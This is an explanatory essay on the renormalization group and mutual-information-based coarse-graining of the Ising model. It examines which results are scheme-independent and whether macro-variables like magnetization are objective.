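# The renormalization group, machine-learned coarse-graining and the objectivity of macroscopic variables

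## Macroscopic variables, coarse-graining and the meanings of objectivity

A macroscopic variable, or macro-variable, is a quantity that summarizes many microscopic details. The pressure of a gas summarizes an enormous number of molecular impacts on a wall, and a price level summarizes millions of separate sales. Such a summary leaves out nearly everything about the system, and countless other summaries are possible. Do people use these particular quantities because of how the system is, or because the quantities are convenient?

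Physics has an unusually exact way to approach that question, called the renormalization group (RG). It is a procedure for following how the description of a system changes as one looks at it on larger and larger scales, and the physicist Kenneth Wilson put it into its modern form in 1971. For many systems, only a few quantities still matter at large scales. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, trained a neural network to find such quantities from raw samples, with no other knowledge of the system.

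### The Ising model

The Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, is the standard test case for these ideas. It is a grid of sites, each with a "spin" of either +1 or −1. Neighboring spins have lower energy when they are equal, but heat disrupts this alignment. A list of all the spins is a microstate. A ten-by-ten grid has 2<sup>100</sup> possible microstates, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The magnetization, which is the average of all the spins, summarizes a microstate in one number.

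At temperature T, a microstate with energy E has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Without an outside magnetic field, the probabilities depend only on the ratio K = J/kT, where J is the strength of the coupling between neighbors. A large K means a cold or strongly coupled magnet. In two or more dimensions the model has a critical temperature, T<sub>c</sub>, below which one direction keeps a majority across the whole grid and above which the ups and downs cancel. Magnetization is therefore an order parameter, a macro-variable whose value distinguishes phases of matter.

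Finding good macro-variables is easy when microscopic fluctuations average out. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), gives hydrodynamics as the standard example, where atomic fluctuations cancel and leave smooth equations for the flow. At a critical point they do not average out. Water and steam become indistinguishable at a pressure of 218 atmospheres and a corresponding temperature, where the fluid contains droplets and bubbles of every size from the atomic to the visible. Those about a micron across scatter light so strongly that the fluid turns milky. In a magnet, the correlation length, which is the distance over which spins tend to line up, becomes infinite at the critical temperature T<sub>c</sub>, so there is no intermediate scale at which the fluctuations can be averaged away.

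### Block spins

Kadanoff (1966), in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc*, proposed dividing the lattice into cells of L sites on a side, with L large but still much smaller than the correlation length. Spins inside such a cell mostly point the same way, so the whole cell can be treated as a single spin, up or down. These block spins sit on a coarser grid and again form an Ising model, which differs from the original only in its distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field.

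Kadanoff's argument explicitly assumes that a two-valued variable is enough to represent a cell and that only neighboring cells interact. From these assumptions he derived relations among nine critical exponents, the powers that describe how a magnet's properties vary near T<sub>c</sub>. For example, β describes how the magnetization vanishes as the temperature rises to T<sub>c</sub>, δ how the magnetization responds to a field at T<sub>c</sub>, and α how the specific heat grows. One of the relations is α + β(1 + δ) = 2, which the exact two-dimensional values α = 0, β = 1/8 and δ = 15 satisfy. In three dimensions, where nobody had an exact solution, his best fit stayed within about two and a half standard deviations of the numerical estimates. He remarked that experimenters could test the relations if an Ising model could be found in nature.

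The chemist Ben Widom had already conjectured the underlying scaling form in 1965, with little justification. According to Wegner's *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (2016), the block spins supplied that justification and prepared the way for Wilson's work.

A rule that replaces a detailed description by one with fewer variables is a coarse-graining. For a block of two by two spins the usual rule is a majority vote, and a coin toss can settle the ties. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, write any such rule as a conditional probability P(X′|X), the chance that the microstate X turns into the coarse description X′. The coarse variables then have an energy function of their own, the effective Hamiltonian H′. One obtains it by adding up the weights of all the microstates that lead to the same coarse description:

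$$e^{-H'(X')} = \sum_X P(X'|X)\, e^{-H(X)}$$

(Both energies are in units of kT.) The formula does not guarantee that H′ will be simple, although Kadanoff had assumed it would be.

### A chain of spins, step by step

There is one case in which the sum comes out exactly and with nothing left over: a line of spins with coupling K and no outside field. The coarse-graining rule is decimation, which keeps every second spin and sums over the two possible values of each of the others. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, work through it for beginners. Take three spins in a row and sum over the middle one. If the outer two agree, the total weight is $e^{2K} + e^{-2K}$, or 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, it is 1 + 1 = 2. A direct coupling K′ between the outer spins would give agreement and disagreement weights in the ratio $e^{2K'}$ to 1. So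 the chain with half its spins missing is again an Ising chain, with

$$e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

In this chain the correlation between neighbors (the average of the product of their spins) is tanh K, and between spins two places apart it is (tanh K)². Decimation leaves the surviving spins, and therefore their correlations, unchanged. But spins that used to be two places apart are now neighbors, so the correlation between neighbors is squared.

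At K = 1, the hyperbolic tangent of K is 0.76 and its square is 0.58, so the new coupling is K′ = 0.66. Another round gives 0.35, and two more give 0.11 and 0.013. Neighboring surviving spins are now sixteen original sites apart and almost independent. The correlation length, measured in lattice spacings, starts at 3.7 and halves at every step because the spacing doubles. At larger scales, the chain therefore looks like a hotter chain. A colder chain takes more rounds to reach weak coupling. At K = 5 the correlation length is about 11,000 sites, and reducing it to roughly one spacing takes thirteen or fourteen rounds.

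A fixed point is a description that coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. The chain has two, K = 0 (complete disorder) and K = ∞ (zero temperature, every spin aligned), and repeated coarse-graining moves every value in between toward 0. Singh and Singh conclude from this that the one-dimensional Ising model has no phase transition at any temperature above zero, which is a well-established result.

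Decimation is harder in two dimensions. On a square grid each spin has four neighbors, and summing it out couples every pair of them, including diagonal pairs, and adds an interaction among all four. Repeating the step produces more and more interactions. Lenggenhager and colleagues cite decimation of the two-dimensional Ising model as one of the known cases where a badly chosen rule fails to give a simple theory, and they conclude that the rule has to suit the problem.

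### Fixed points, relevance and universality

Wilson recalls that he tried many ways to derive a transformation with a small, fixed number of couplings, like Kadanoff's, and that none of them worked. He then let each step produce any number of couplings, in the hope that only a few would affect the system's behavior. In *Renormalization group and critical phenomena* (1971), he recast Kadanoff's picture as differential equations and added an "irrelevant" variable. The scaling laws then follow only if the solution approaches a fixed point. Years later he kept 418 couplings in a brute-force calculation for the two-dimensional Ising model and found that the shortest-range ones mattered most.

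Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, slightly disturb a fixed point and apply one step that enlarges the length scale by a factor b. Each independent kind of disturbance changes by a factor of b<sup>y</sup>, with its own value of y. Physicists call a disturbance relevant if y is positive, so that it grows from step to step, irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks, and marginal if y = 0, so that it stays the same size to a first approximation. These definitions do not refer to anyone's interests.

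The fixed point of interest for the two-dimensional Ising model has exactly two relevant directions. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, gives their exponents as y = 1 for an offset from the critical temperature and y = 15/8 for a magnetic field. Doubling the length scale therefore multiplies a temperature offset by 2 and a field by 2<sup>15/8</sup>, about 3.7. A temperature offset of one part in a thousand reaches order one after ten doublings, and a field of the same size does so after five or six. By then the rule for small disturbances no longer applies. All other disturbances shrink, including the microscopic differences between square, triangular and hexagonal grids. A disturbance with y = −2, for example, falls to a quarter of its size at each doubling and to about a millionth after ten.

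When the side of a block doubles, the typical size of its total spin at the critical point grows by a factor of 3.7. The larger block holds four times as many spins. If the spins were independent, the typical total would only double, since random signs mostly cancel. If they all pointed the same way, it would quadruple. Critical spins are close to this second case, and *Conformal Measure Ensembles and Planar Ising Magnetization* (2020) states their scaling law as a mathematical theorem. An outside field acts on the total, so its effect on a block grows by the same factor.

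The same numbers determine how quickly correlations fall with distance at the critical point. A quantity's correlations fall as r<sup>−2Δ</sup>, where r is distance and Δ, the quantity's scaling dimension, equals the dimension of space minus y. Δ is therefore 2 − 15/8 = 1/8 for the spin and 2 − 1 = 1 for the local energy, which records whether neighbors agree. When the distance increases sixteenfold, the correlation between spins drops by half, while the correlation between local energies drops to 1/256 of its value. Quantities with a lower scaling dimension are more relevant. According to Nelson and Fisher, the most relevant direction normally identifies the order parameter, and in this sense the RG picks out magnetization. A physicist who had never thought of averaging the spins could still find magnetization by looking for the disturbance that grows fastest.

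Because irrelevant differences die away, systems with different microscopic details can end up at the same fixed point and share their large-scale behavior near a critical point. Robert Griffiths and Kadanoff independently proposed this hypothesis, called universality, in 1970, as Niss recounts in a historical study of the Ising model. Wilson could point to boiling fluids, magnets and alloys whose measured exponents agree, so many real systems do behave like the Ising model near their critical points. The exponents of an ordinary critical point still depend on the dimension of space and on how many components the microscopic variable has. *Charting the scaling region of the Ising universality class in two and three dimensions* (2020) notes that members of the class differ in their amplitudes, the prefactors that multiply the power laws, although certain combinations of amplitudes are the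 same for all members.

### Mutual information

Scaling dimensions apply to systems with a known fixed point. Mutual information is a more general measure, taken from information theory, of how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually expressed in bits.

Toss two fair coins separately. Seeing the first is no help in guessing the second, and the mutual information is zero. Now glue them together so that they always land the same way up. Seeing one settles the other, which is worth exactly 1 bit. In between, suppose a loose hinge makes them agree nine times out of ten. The general formula is

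$$I(A:B) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

and here the two agreeing outcomes have probability 0.45 each and the two disagreeing ones 0.05 each. The sum comes to 0.53 bits. That is perhaps less than one would guess for coins that agree 90 percent of the time, but a bettor with no information at all would already be right half the time. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats.)

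Neighboring spins in the chain with K = 1 agree 88 percent of the time and share 0.47 bits of mutual information. Spins eight places apart share about 0.009 bits. Mutual information detects any statistical dependence, including kinds that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses, and we can use it without deciding in advance which feature of a region to look at. Koch-Janusz and Ringel could therefore use it as a criterion for choosing macro-variables, keeping the summary of a block that has the most mutual information with the distant rest of the system.

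### What "objective" can mean

If a procedure like this returns magnetization every time, whether magnetization is an objective feature of the magnet still depends on what "objective" means. The word can express at least three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

One claim of objectivity is that a result is scheme-independent, meaning that it stays the same when the scheme changes. A scheme is a particular way of carrying out renormalization, such as majority-rule blocks or decimation. Surveyors who measure a lake's area with finer and finer grids converge on one figure, whatever the shape of the grid cells. But the measured length of a ragged shoreline keeps growing as the measuring stick gets shorter, so a length means little unless the stick's length is also given. Renormalization yields both kinds of quantity. Nelson and Fisher constructed a continuous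 range of renormalization groups for the Ising chain, and all of them gave the same critical exponents, while certain more detailed quantities (the nonlinear scaling fields) changed from group to group. Scheme-independence is distinct from universality, which is agreement between different materials and does not establish that different methods agree.

A variable can also be question-relative, meaning that the system determines it only once someone has specified what they want to predict. For example, the single number that best describes a parcel is its weight for someone carrying it upstairs, but its thickness for someone pushing it through a letterbox. Neither person chooses the answer, which depends on the parcel's properties, but those properties don't determine which question is being asked. The definition that Koch-Janusz and Ringel use appears to be question-relative. They call a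 degree of freedom relevant when it governs the system's behavior at long distances, and someone who cared only about how one atom affects the next would want to keep a different one.

The most ambitious claim is that a variable is interest-independent, meaning that it is fixed without anyone choosing what to predict. A shaken jar of oil and water, left to stand, separates into two layers whether or not anyone has plans for the jar. But the molecules also have their positions regardless of anyone's plans, so the existence of the layers isn't enough to support the claim. The layers must also *belong* in a large-scale description of the jar in a way that an arbitrary sorting of its molecules does not, even if no one had any use for the description. It is much harder to say whether physics can establish this without tacitly assuming a purpose.

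A quantity can be both scheme-independent and question-relative. A parcel's weight is the same on every accurate scale, but it can't be used to work out whether the parcel will fit through a letterbox. Agreement among methods is therefore weak evidence of interest-independence if all the methods have the same question built into them. Block spins and decimation, for example, differ considerably in detail, but both are designed to find out what matters at large scales.

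The first question is whether a physical system fixes its own macro-variables, and if so, in which of these senses. The critical Ising model is about the most favorable case, with a known energy function, a regular grid and exact solutions to check against. The second question is whether a favorable answer would carry over to variables such as health, money or suffering, which are the kind that people's values concern. Any argument that human concepts are objective in the same way as magnetization requires that it does. But money can be metal, paper or an entry in a bank's computer, and it is not obvious what would correspond to the grid, or what doubling the length scale of an economy would mean.

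## Which results of renormalization survive a change of method

Scheme-independence is the easiest kind of objectivity to test, because a physicist can coarse-grain the same magnet in two ways and compare the results. The critical exponents agree between schemes, with an exception that Wegner identified in 1974, but the fixed points and effective Hamiltonians generally differ.

### Why the exponents agree

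Take a magnet whose temperature is off the critical value by a small fraction t. Its correlation length ξ is a physical distance, which a scattering experiment can measure without any renormalization. One coarse-graining step makes the grid spacing b times larger, so ξ, counted in spacings, becomes b times smaller. The same step multiplies the offset t by b<sup>y</sup>. Therefore

$$\xi(b^{y} t) = \xi(t)/b, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad \xi \propto t^{-1/y}.$$

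In the two-dimensional Ising model, y is 1, so halving the offset doubles the correlation length. A scheme that gave a different y would predict the wrong correlation length for the same magnet.

No such argument applies to the position of the fixed point. Couplings that stay the same under one rule usually change under another. As early as 1974, van Beyeren, Gallavotti and Knops remarked in *Conservation Laws in the Hierarchical Model* that many fixed points and many transformations may correspond to one universality class.

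Some of the growth factors b<sup>y</sup> change from one scheme to another, because real schemes differ in more than how they label the couplings. If they differed only in labels, the fixed point would have different coordinates but every growth factor would stay the same, just as the eigenvalues of a matrix do under a change of coordinates.

### Redundant operators

The results that change with the method belong to operators that Wegner called redundant. An operator here is a quantity, such as the local energy, that one can add to a Hamiltonian as a disturbance. *Fundamentals of the Exact Renormalization Group* (2010) defines a redundant disturbance as one that a change of variables can undo, provided each new variable depends almost entirely on nearby old variables.

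The simplest case is a change of units. Many theories replace the two-valued spin with a continuous field φ. If the energy contains rφ² + uφ⁴ and we measure the field in units twice as large, these terms become 4rφ² + 16uφ⁴. This changes the couplings without changing the magnet. *Exact renormalization group equations and the field theoretical approach to critical phenomena* therefore finds a line of equivalent fixed points, one for each normalization of the field. More complicated redefinitions, such as adding a little φ³ to φ, produce further redundant disturbances.

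Wegner showed that the scaling dimensions of redundant operators can change under nonlinear changes of scheme, as *Exact critical exponents for vector operators in the 3d Ising model* (2018) recounts. *Essential renormalisation group* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the exponents of redundant operators are entirely scheme-dependent, while those of the remaining "scaling operators" are universal. It adds that a standard calculation produces infinitely many redundant operators, which the physicist has to disregard.

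A positive y does not by itself make a disturbance physically important. For example, adding the same constant energy to every site has y equal to the dimension of space. In the two-dimensional Ising model this is 2, larger than the magnetic field's 15/8. The constant grows faster than any other disturbance but has no effect on the critical behavior, so Wegner put it in a class of its own. A search for the fastest-growing disturbance finds magnetization only if we first exclude the constant and the redundant operators. We exclude them on physical grounds, because neither changes how the magnet behaves at large scales.

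Redundancy also explains how the fixed point can move. The exact renormalization group has infinitely many versions, as *Redundant operators in the exact renormalisation group* (2013) notes, and *Remarks on Exact RG Equations* (2011) derives how the fixed point shifts between versions. These shifts lie within the redundant directions.

People who run simulations have tried to exploit the fixed point's dependence on the block rule. Each round of blocking shrinks the simulated lattice, so they can run only a few rounds, and the results are clean only near the fixed point. *Improved Monte Carlo renormalization group methods* (1984) suggested adjusting the rule to bring the fixed point closer to the model under study. In the same year Robert Swendsen proposed optimizing the transformation, on the grounds that changing it moves the fixed point. Michael Fisher and Mohit Randeria objected in 1986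 that the fixed point can't be moved to an arbitrary place. Close to the critical temperature, most magnets show small deviations from pure power laws, caused by irrelevant disturbances that are not redundant. A fixed point has no such disturbances, so no rule can place it on a model that shows those deviations.

### Decimation on a square grid

In the chain, each removed spin had only two neighbors, and one new coupling was enough to match one ratio of weights. On a square grid, remove every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. The survivors form a new square grid, tilted by 45 degrees and with spacing √2 times larger, and each removed spin sat in the middle of one of the new squares. Summing over its two values gives the four corners a weight of 2 cosh(KS), where S is the sum of the corner spins. At the critical coupling, K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.44, the weights are simple numbers:

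| Corner spins | S | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | ±4 | 6 |
| Three against one | ±2 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Two against two | 0 | 2 |

Couplings along the sides of the square can't reproduce these weights. When one corner spin differs from the other three, two sides join equal spins and two join unequal spins. The same is true when two adjacent corners have one spin and the other two have the opposite spin. Side couplings would therefore give both patterns the same weight, but decimation gives the first a weight of 2.83 and the second a weight of 2.

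Matching all three weights takes a coupling B between every pair of corners, diagonals included, and a coupling C that multiplies the product of all four spins:

$$B = \tfrac18 \ln\cosh 4K, \qquad C = \tfrac18 \ln\cosh 4K - \tfrac12 \ln\cosh 2K.$$

Each side belongs to two squares and receives B twice. Starting from a single coupling of 0.44, one round of decimation produces a nearest-neighbor coupling of 0.275, a next-nearest-neighbor coupling of 0.137 and a four-spin coupling of −0.036. The next round is harder because the diagonal couplings join spins that are both to be removed, so those spins can no longer be summed over one at a time. This round also produces longer-range pair couplings and six-spin couplings. Couplings among an odd number of spins never appear, because flipping every spin leaves the original energy unchanged.

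Decimation would not reach a critical fixed point even if one could keep all these couplings. At the critical point the correlation between distant spins falls as r<sup>−1/4</sup>, and decimation doesn't change the correlations between the surviving spins. Each doubling of the lattice spacing therefore multiplies the correlation at a given number of spacings by 2<sup>−1/4</sup>, or about 0.84, but at a fixed point it would have to stay the same. Rescaling a continuous field at every step can compensate for this, but spins that must be +1 or −1 can't be rescaled.

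### When no effective Hamiltonian exists

The effective Hamiltonians discussed so far have been complicated, but in some cases none exists. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* (van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, 1992) proved this by extending an argument of Robert Israel's. The formula for H′ always works on a finite grid, but sharp phase transitions occur only on an infinite one. There the total energy is infinite, and one has to ask whether any set of local interactions would produce the probabilities of the coarse spins. The paper allows interactions of any range and among any number of spins, as long as their strengths add up to a finite total. It proves that a given rule leads from one interaction to at most one effective interaction, and sometimes to none.

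Two rounds of checkerboard decimation show how this happens. Together they keep only the spins whose two coordinates are both even. When these survivors are fixed in an alternating pattern of plus and minus, their effects on any removed spin between two of them cancel, so the removed spins behave like a separate magnet with no outside field. If K exceeds about 0.76, a temperature below roughly 58 percent of critical, this magnet has two phases. Survivors very far away can determine which phase it is in, and the phase influences a survivor in the middle, even though every survivor in between is fixed. With a reasonable Hamiltonian, such influence would fade as the fixed region grew. The exact alternating pattern has probability zero on an infinite grid, but patterns that match it over a large region do not, and van Enter and colleagues showed that this is enough to rule out an effective Hamiltonian.

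At low temperature, their theorems cover decimation with a spacing of two or more, averages over blocks with sides of even length and, in two dimensions, majority votes on seven-by-seven blocks. They had no proof for majority votes on two-by-two or three-by-three blocks, though they thought the obstacles were technical. At high temperature the map is well-defined, but no phase transitions occur there. They wrote that very little was known near the critical point, where physicists most want to use the method.

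According to Arz (2026), in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, only a few of the proven failures of the renormalization map on Hamiltonians occur at or above the critical temperature, and whether the map exists at a critical point is still an open question. He proposes building the theory from a sequence of ever larger finite grids, on which an effective Hamiltonian always exists, and hopes this will help establish nontrivial fixed points.

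In all these examples, only the effective Hamiltonian fails to exist. The block spins and their probabilities are still well defined, so the missing Hamiltonian is no evidence that the macro-variables are unreal. It does make the effective Hamiltonian a poor candidate for a property that the system alone determines.

### Fixed points computed as tensors

Recent work avoids the long list of couplings by representing the magnet as a tensor network, a grid of identical tables of numbers. Each table has four indices and shares one with each neighbor. Multiplying the entries and summing over all the indices gives the total weight of all microstates, from which the thermodynamics follows. A renormalization step replaces several tables with one and leaves the total unchanged. Doing this exactly would require ever larger tables, so programs truncate them at some size.

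Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2024), in *Rotations, Negative Eigenvalues, and Newton Method in Tensor Network Renormalization Group*, allowed 30 values per index, or 810,000 entries. They computed a critical fixed point of the two-dimensional Ising model for an existing algorithm and for a version of it that also turns the lattice by 90 degrees at each step:

| Quantity | Exact value | Without rotation | With rotation |
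|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of a temperature offset | 2 | 1.9996 | 1.9996 |
| Growth factor of a magnetic field | 3.668016 | 3.6684 | 3.668014 |
| Factor of the slowest-shrinking disturbance that respects up-down symmetry | none | 0.6322 | 0.7757 |
| Largest entry of the fixed-point table | none | 0.3411 | 0.3520 |

The factors in the third row belong to a redundant disturbance, and they differ between the two algorithms, as expected from Wegner's analysis. The algorithms share most of their steps, so their agreement with each other on the first two rows is weak evidence. Their agreement with the exact solution, which the calculation did not use, is much stronger evidence.

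The rotation also affects how many fixed points there are. Stretching a critical magnet in one direction leaves it critical, so the ordinary algorithm has a continuous two-parameter family of fixed points. A quarter turn converts a horizontal stretch into a vertical one. This reverses the sign of the disturbance at each step and leaves the unstretched fixed point isolated. Ebel and colleagues could then solve for it directly, to an accuracy of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. Earlier work, which iterated from the critical temperature, had reached 10<sup>−5</sup> at best. A fixed point can also lack a symmetry that the magnet has. The critical magnet looks the same in all directions at large scales, but entries of the table that this symmetry would make equal come out as 0.2107 and 0.1969, because the algorithm treats the directions differently.

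These results are all numerical. The companion paper, *Transfer Matrix and Lattice Dilatation Operator for High-Quality Fixed Points* (2024), states that the exact critical fixed point and the exact map that would have that fixed point are both unknown. Truncation can also make the computed spectrum drift over successive steps at a critical point, according to *Algebraic Tensor Network Renormalization and Holographic duality* (2026).

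The rigorous results are more modest. In *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance*, Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2025) take a tensor of unlimited size, fix one entry at 1, split the rest into 63 parts, and put an upper bound on the size of each part. A computer then calculates the bounds after each renormalization step, accounting for rounding errors, until they start to shrink. From then on they must keep shrinking, and the tensor must approach the fixed point of complete disorder. For the Ising model, the proof works up to K = 0.12, well below the critical value of 0.44. Ebel and colleagues think a similar proof for the critical fixed point is within reach, but they don't yet have one.

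### How much of the block variable is a choice

The block spin, like the fixed point and the Hamiltonian, depends on the scheme. A two-by-two block could be summarized by its average, by a majority vote or by a copy of its upper left spin, and the copy will often differ from the vote. But all three change sign when every spin in the magnet flips, and at the critical point their correlations all fall as r<sup>−1/4</sup> at large distances. This is because each contains the same scaling operator, plus contributions that decay faster. The prefactor differs between schemes. A summary that ignores the sign, such as whether all four spins agree, contains the scaling operator of the local energy instead, and its correlations fall as r<sup>−2</sup>.

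The magnet's physics therefore determines that its leading large-scale variable changes sign with the spins and has a scaling dimension of 1/8. These facts and the universality class are scheme-independent in the full sense, although the evidence for them comes more from exact solutions and numerical agreement than from a rigorous theory of the fixed point. They give no reason to prefer the vote to the average or the copy. Bertoni and Renes (2021) observe in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* that there is no unique way to remove degrees of freedom, and that some ways work noticeably better than others. Choosing among them requires a further criterion, such as how simple the effective Hamiltonian is or how much information the block variable keeps.

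## Mathematical results on choosing variables by mutual information

The scaling operators do not favor the vote, the average or the copy as a summary of a block. Mutual information can rank them using only the probabilities of the microstates, without a Hamiltonian or a known fixed point. Whether the highest-ranked summary should count as the system's own macro-variable depends on what one can prove about it.

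### Block, buffer and environment

Koch-Janusz and Ringel divide the system into three regions. The block V contains the spins to be summarized, the buffer B is a shell around the block of about the same width, and the environment E is the rest of the system. A coarse-graining rule P(H|V) turns the block's pattern of spins into a value of the coarse variable H (for "hidden", not the Hamiltonian). They choose the rule that maximizes I(H:E), the real-space mutual information (RSMI).

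Neighboring spins share a lot of information that is irrelevant at large scales, and the buffer excludes it from the score. The score can't exceed the entropy of H, which is at most one bit for a two-valued variable. It also can't exceed I(V:E), because H depends on the environment only through the block.

The score is easy to calculate for the Ising chain. With blocks of two spins and a buffer of one spin on either side, we can compare a rule that copies the left spin, which amounts to decimation, with one that takes a majority vote and breaks ties by a coin toss.

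| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the block has about the environment | 0.00014 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Share kept by the copy | 50% | 76% |
| Share kept by the vote | 30% | 74% |

When the coupling is weak, each spin in the block carries information almost entirely about its own side of the chain. The copy preserves one spin's information in full, while the vote preserves only part of the information from both, which is less in total. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) states that an optimal rule exists for a given system. This is true once the regions and the possible values of H are fixed, but the rule need not be unique. In the chain, copying the right spin preserves exactly as much information as copying the left.

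### The information bottleneck

RSMI limits the size of H in advance. An older method, the information bottleneck, puts a price on information instead. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it around 2000 as a general theory of compression, with no particular connection to physics. Its user supplies the data V and a second variable E, the relevance variable, and looks for the rule P(H|V) that minimizes

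$$I(V;H) - \beta\, I(H;E).$$

The first term is the amount of information H stores about the data, and the second is how much of that information is about E. The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms (it is neither the critical exponent β nor a temperature). If V is a recording of speech and E is its transcript, a good H keeps the words and drops the background noise.

H can never contain more information about E than about V. So for β up to 1, the penalty for information about V is at least as large as the reward for information about E, and an H that is independent of V is optimal. As β rises past 1, the optimal H stays independent of V until β reaches a threshold, where H begins to depend on one feature of V. More features enter at higher thresholds.

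For very large β the storage term hardly matters, and minimizing the expression amounts to maximizing I(H;E). If H could take unlimited values, it would then keep all the information in the block about the environment. If H can take only two values, for example, the problem is to find the two-valued summary with the most information about E, which is the RSMI problem. RSMI is therefore the large-β limit of the information bottleneck at a fixed number of states of H. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the two methods as different ways of controlling the same compression, and RSMI as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems.

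### How scaling dimensions enter

In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2020) used the information bottleneck to connect mutual information with the renormalization group. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the first feature to enter H is the operator with the lowest scaling dimension.

The magnet is wrapped around a long cylinder, with L spins in each ring. V, B and E are successive stretches of the cylinder, and the buffer B is L<sub>B</sub> rings long. The calculation uses a transfer matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of ring patterns. Each entry is the statistical weight of placing those two patterns side by side, so multiplying the matrix by itself sums over all the rings in between. In the Ising chain, each ring is a single spin, so the matrix has only four entries, $e^{K}$ where the two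 spins agree and $e^{-K}$ where they differ. Its eigenvalues are 2 cosh K and 2 sinh K, and their ratio, tanh K, is the factor by which correlations fall with each step.

The same thing happens on the cylinder, but with more eigenvalues. Call them λ<sub>0</sub>, λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on, from the largest down. Each eigenvector represents one pattern of influence between the two ends of the buffer, and crossing the buffer weakens that influence by a factor of (λ<sub>i</sub>/λ<sub>0</sub>)<sup>L<sub>B</sub></sup>. At a critical point, and for large L, a classical result ties these ratios to the scaling dimensions:

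$$\lambda_i/\lambda_0 = e^{-2\pi\Delta_i/L}.$$

If the buffer is wide, everything except the contribution of λ<sub>1</sub> becomes negligible. The probability of a block pattern v, given the environment pattern e, is then

$$P(v|e) = P(v)\,[1 + \epsilon\, r_v r_e], \qquad \epsilon = (\lambda_1/\lambda_0)^{L_B}.$$

Here r<sub>v</sub> is a single number computed from the ring of the block that faces the environment. The corresponding number for the environment is r<sub>e</sub>, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. For the Ising model, Gordon and colleagues identify r<sub>v</sub> with the magnetization of that ring.

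Two blocks with the same r<sub>v</sub> therefore lead to the same predictions about the environment E. An H that distinguished between them would store more information without gaining any about E, so the optimal H depends on the block only through r<sub>v</sub>. The largest eigenvalue, λ<sub>0</sub>, corresponds to the added constant that Wegner had to put in a separate class. Here it drops out automatically, because its number is 1 for every block and so carries no information.

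The threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose H is +1 or −1 with probabilities (1 ± m r<sub>v</sub>)/2, where the small number m measures how strongly H depends on the block. Storing this much costs m²/2 nats. The buffer weakens the dependence by a factor of ε, so H has only ε²m²/2 nats about the environment, and the expression to minimize is

$$\frac{m^2}{2}\,(1 - \beta\epsilon^2).$$

As long as βε² is below 1, any dependence on the block makes the total worse and the best choice is m = 0. The first transition therefore comes at

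$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \epsilon^2 = e^{-4\pi\Delta_1 L_B/L}.$$

Beyond the threshold, m grows as the square root of the distance from it, much as magnetization does in the simplest theories of a magnet cooled below its critical temperature.

In the two-dimensional Ising model, the spin has the lowest scaling dimension, Δ = 1/8. With a buffer as long as the circumference (L<sub>B</sub> = L), its ε² is e<sup>−π/2</sup>, or 0.21, and H begins to depend on the magnetization at β ≈ 4.8. The next operator is the local energy, with Δ = 1. Its ε² is e<sup>−4π</sup>, about 3.5 millionths, so on its own it would not affect H until β reached about 287,000. The buffer suppresses the energy 60,000 times more than the spin. Doubling the buffer's length raises that factor to about 3.6 billion, which isolates the leading operator more cleanly. It also reduces the total information across the buffer from roughly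 0.15 bits to 0.03, which leaves less signal for finding that operator.

### How far the result reaches

Gordon and colleagues checked the threshold numerically on a critical Ising cylinder only three spins around, with a buffer of nine rings. They fed the exact probabilities into a standard bottleneck algorithm, without giving it any information about scaling dimensions or transfer matrices. The transition appeared between β = 146.340 and 146.350, in agreement with the value of 146.345 predicted from the transfer-matrix eigenvalues.

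The match is excellent, but it tests only part of the argument. With Δ = 1/8 and L<sub>B</sub>/L = 3, the scaling formula predicts a threshold of e<sup>3π/2</sup>, or about 111, but a cylinder three spins around is too thin for that formula to apply. The experiment therefore confirmed the link between the bottleneck and the transfer matrix, while the link between the transfer matrix and scaling dimensions rests on older results for large L. Gordon and colleagues make this distinction explicitly.

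The derivation assumes a system in equilibrium with short-range interactions, a buffer much longer than the circumference, and a single most relevant operator. The answer can be read as a scaling dimension only if the system is also critical. Away from criticality, the optimal H still depends on the most persistent eigenvector, but that eigenvector has no scaling dimension. The explicit solution holds only near the first transition. Gordon and colleagues list disordered systems and systems out of equilibrium as future work.

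The result goes beyond the definition of scaling dimension because the proof covers every possible function of the block, including complicated nonlinear ones, and shows that none predicts distant regions better than an operator with a low scaling dimension. One could still object that this is close to a tautology, since the correlations of such an operator by definition fall slowly with distance, so it should predict distant regions well. The objection has some merit, and Gordon and colleagues themselves say that the connections they formalize ought to be intuitive.

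In another example from the same paper, each Ising spin is replaced by the product of two auxiliary spins, and the energy depends only on these products. Flipping both auxiliary spins at a site changes the microstate without changing anything physical, so the model has a spurious symmetry at every site. Averaging the auxiliary spins would be useless. The optimal H is still the magnetization, now written as a sum of products, because mutual information depends on the probabilities and not on the names of the microscopic variables. Two physicists who started from the two descriptions would arrive at the same macro-variable, which in this sense is independent of the describer.

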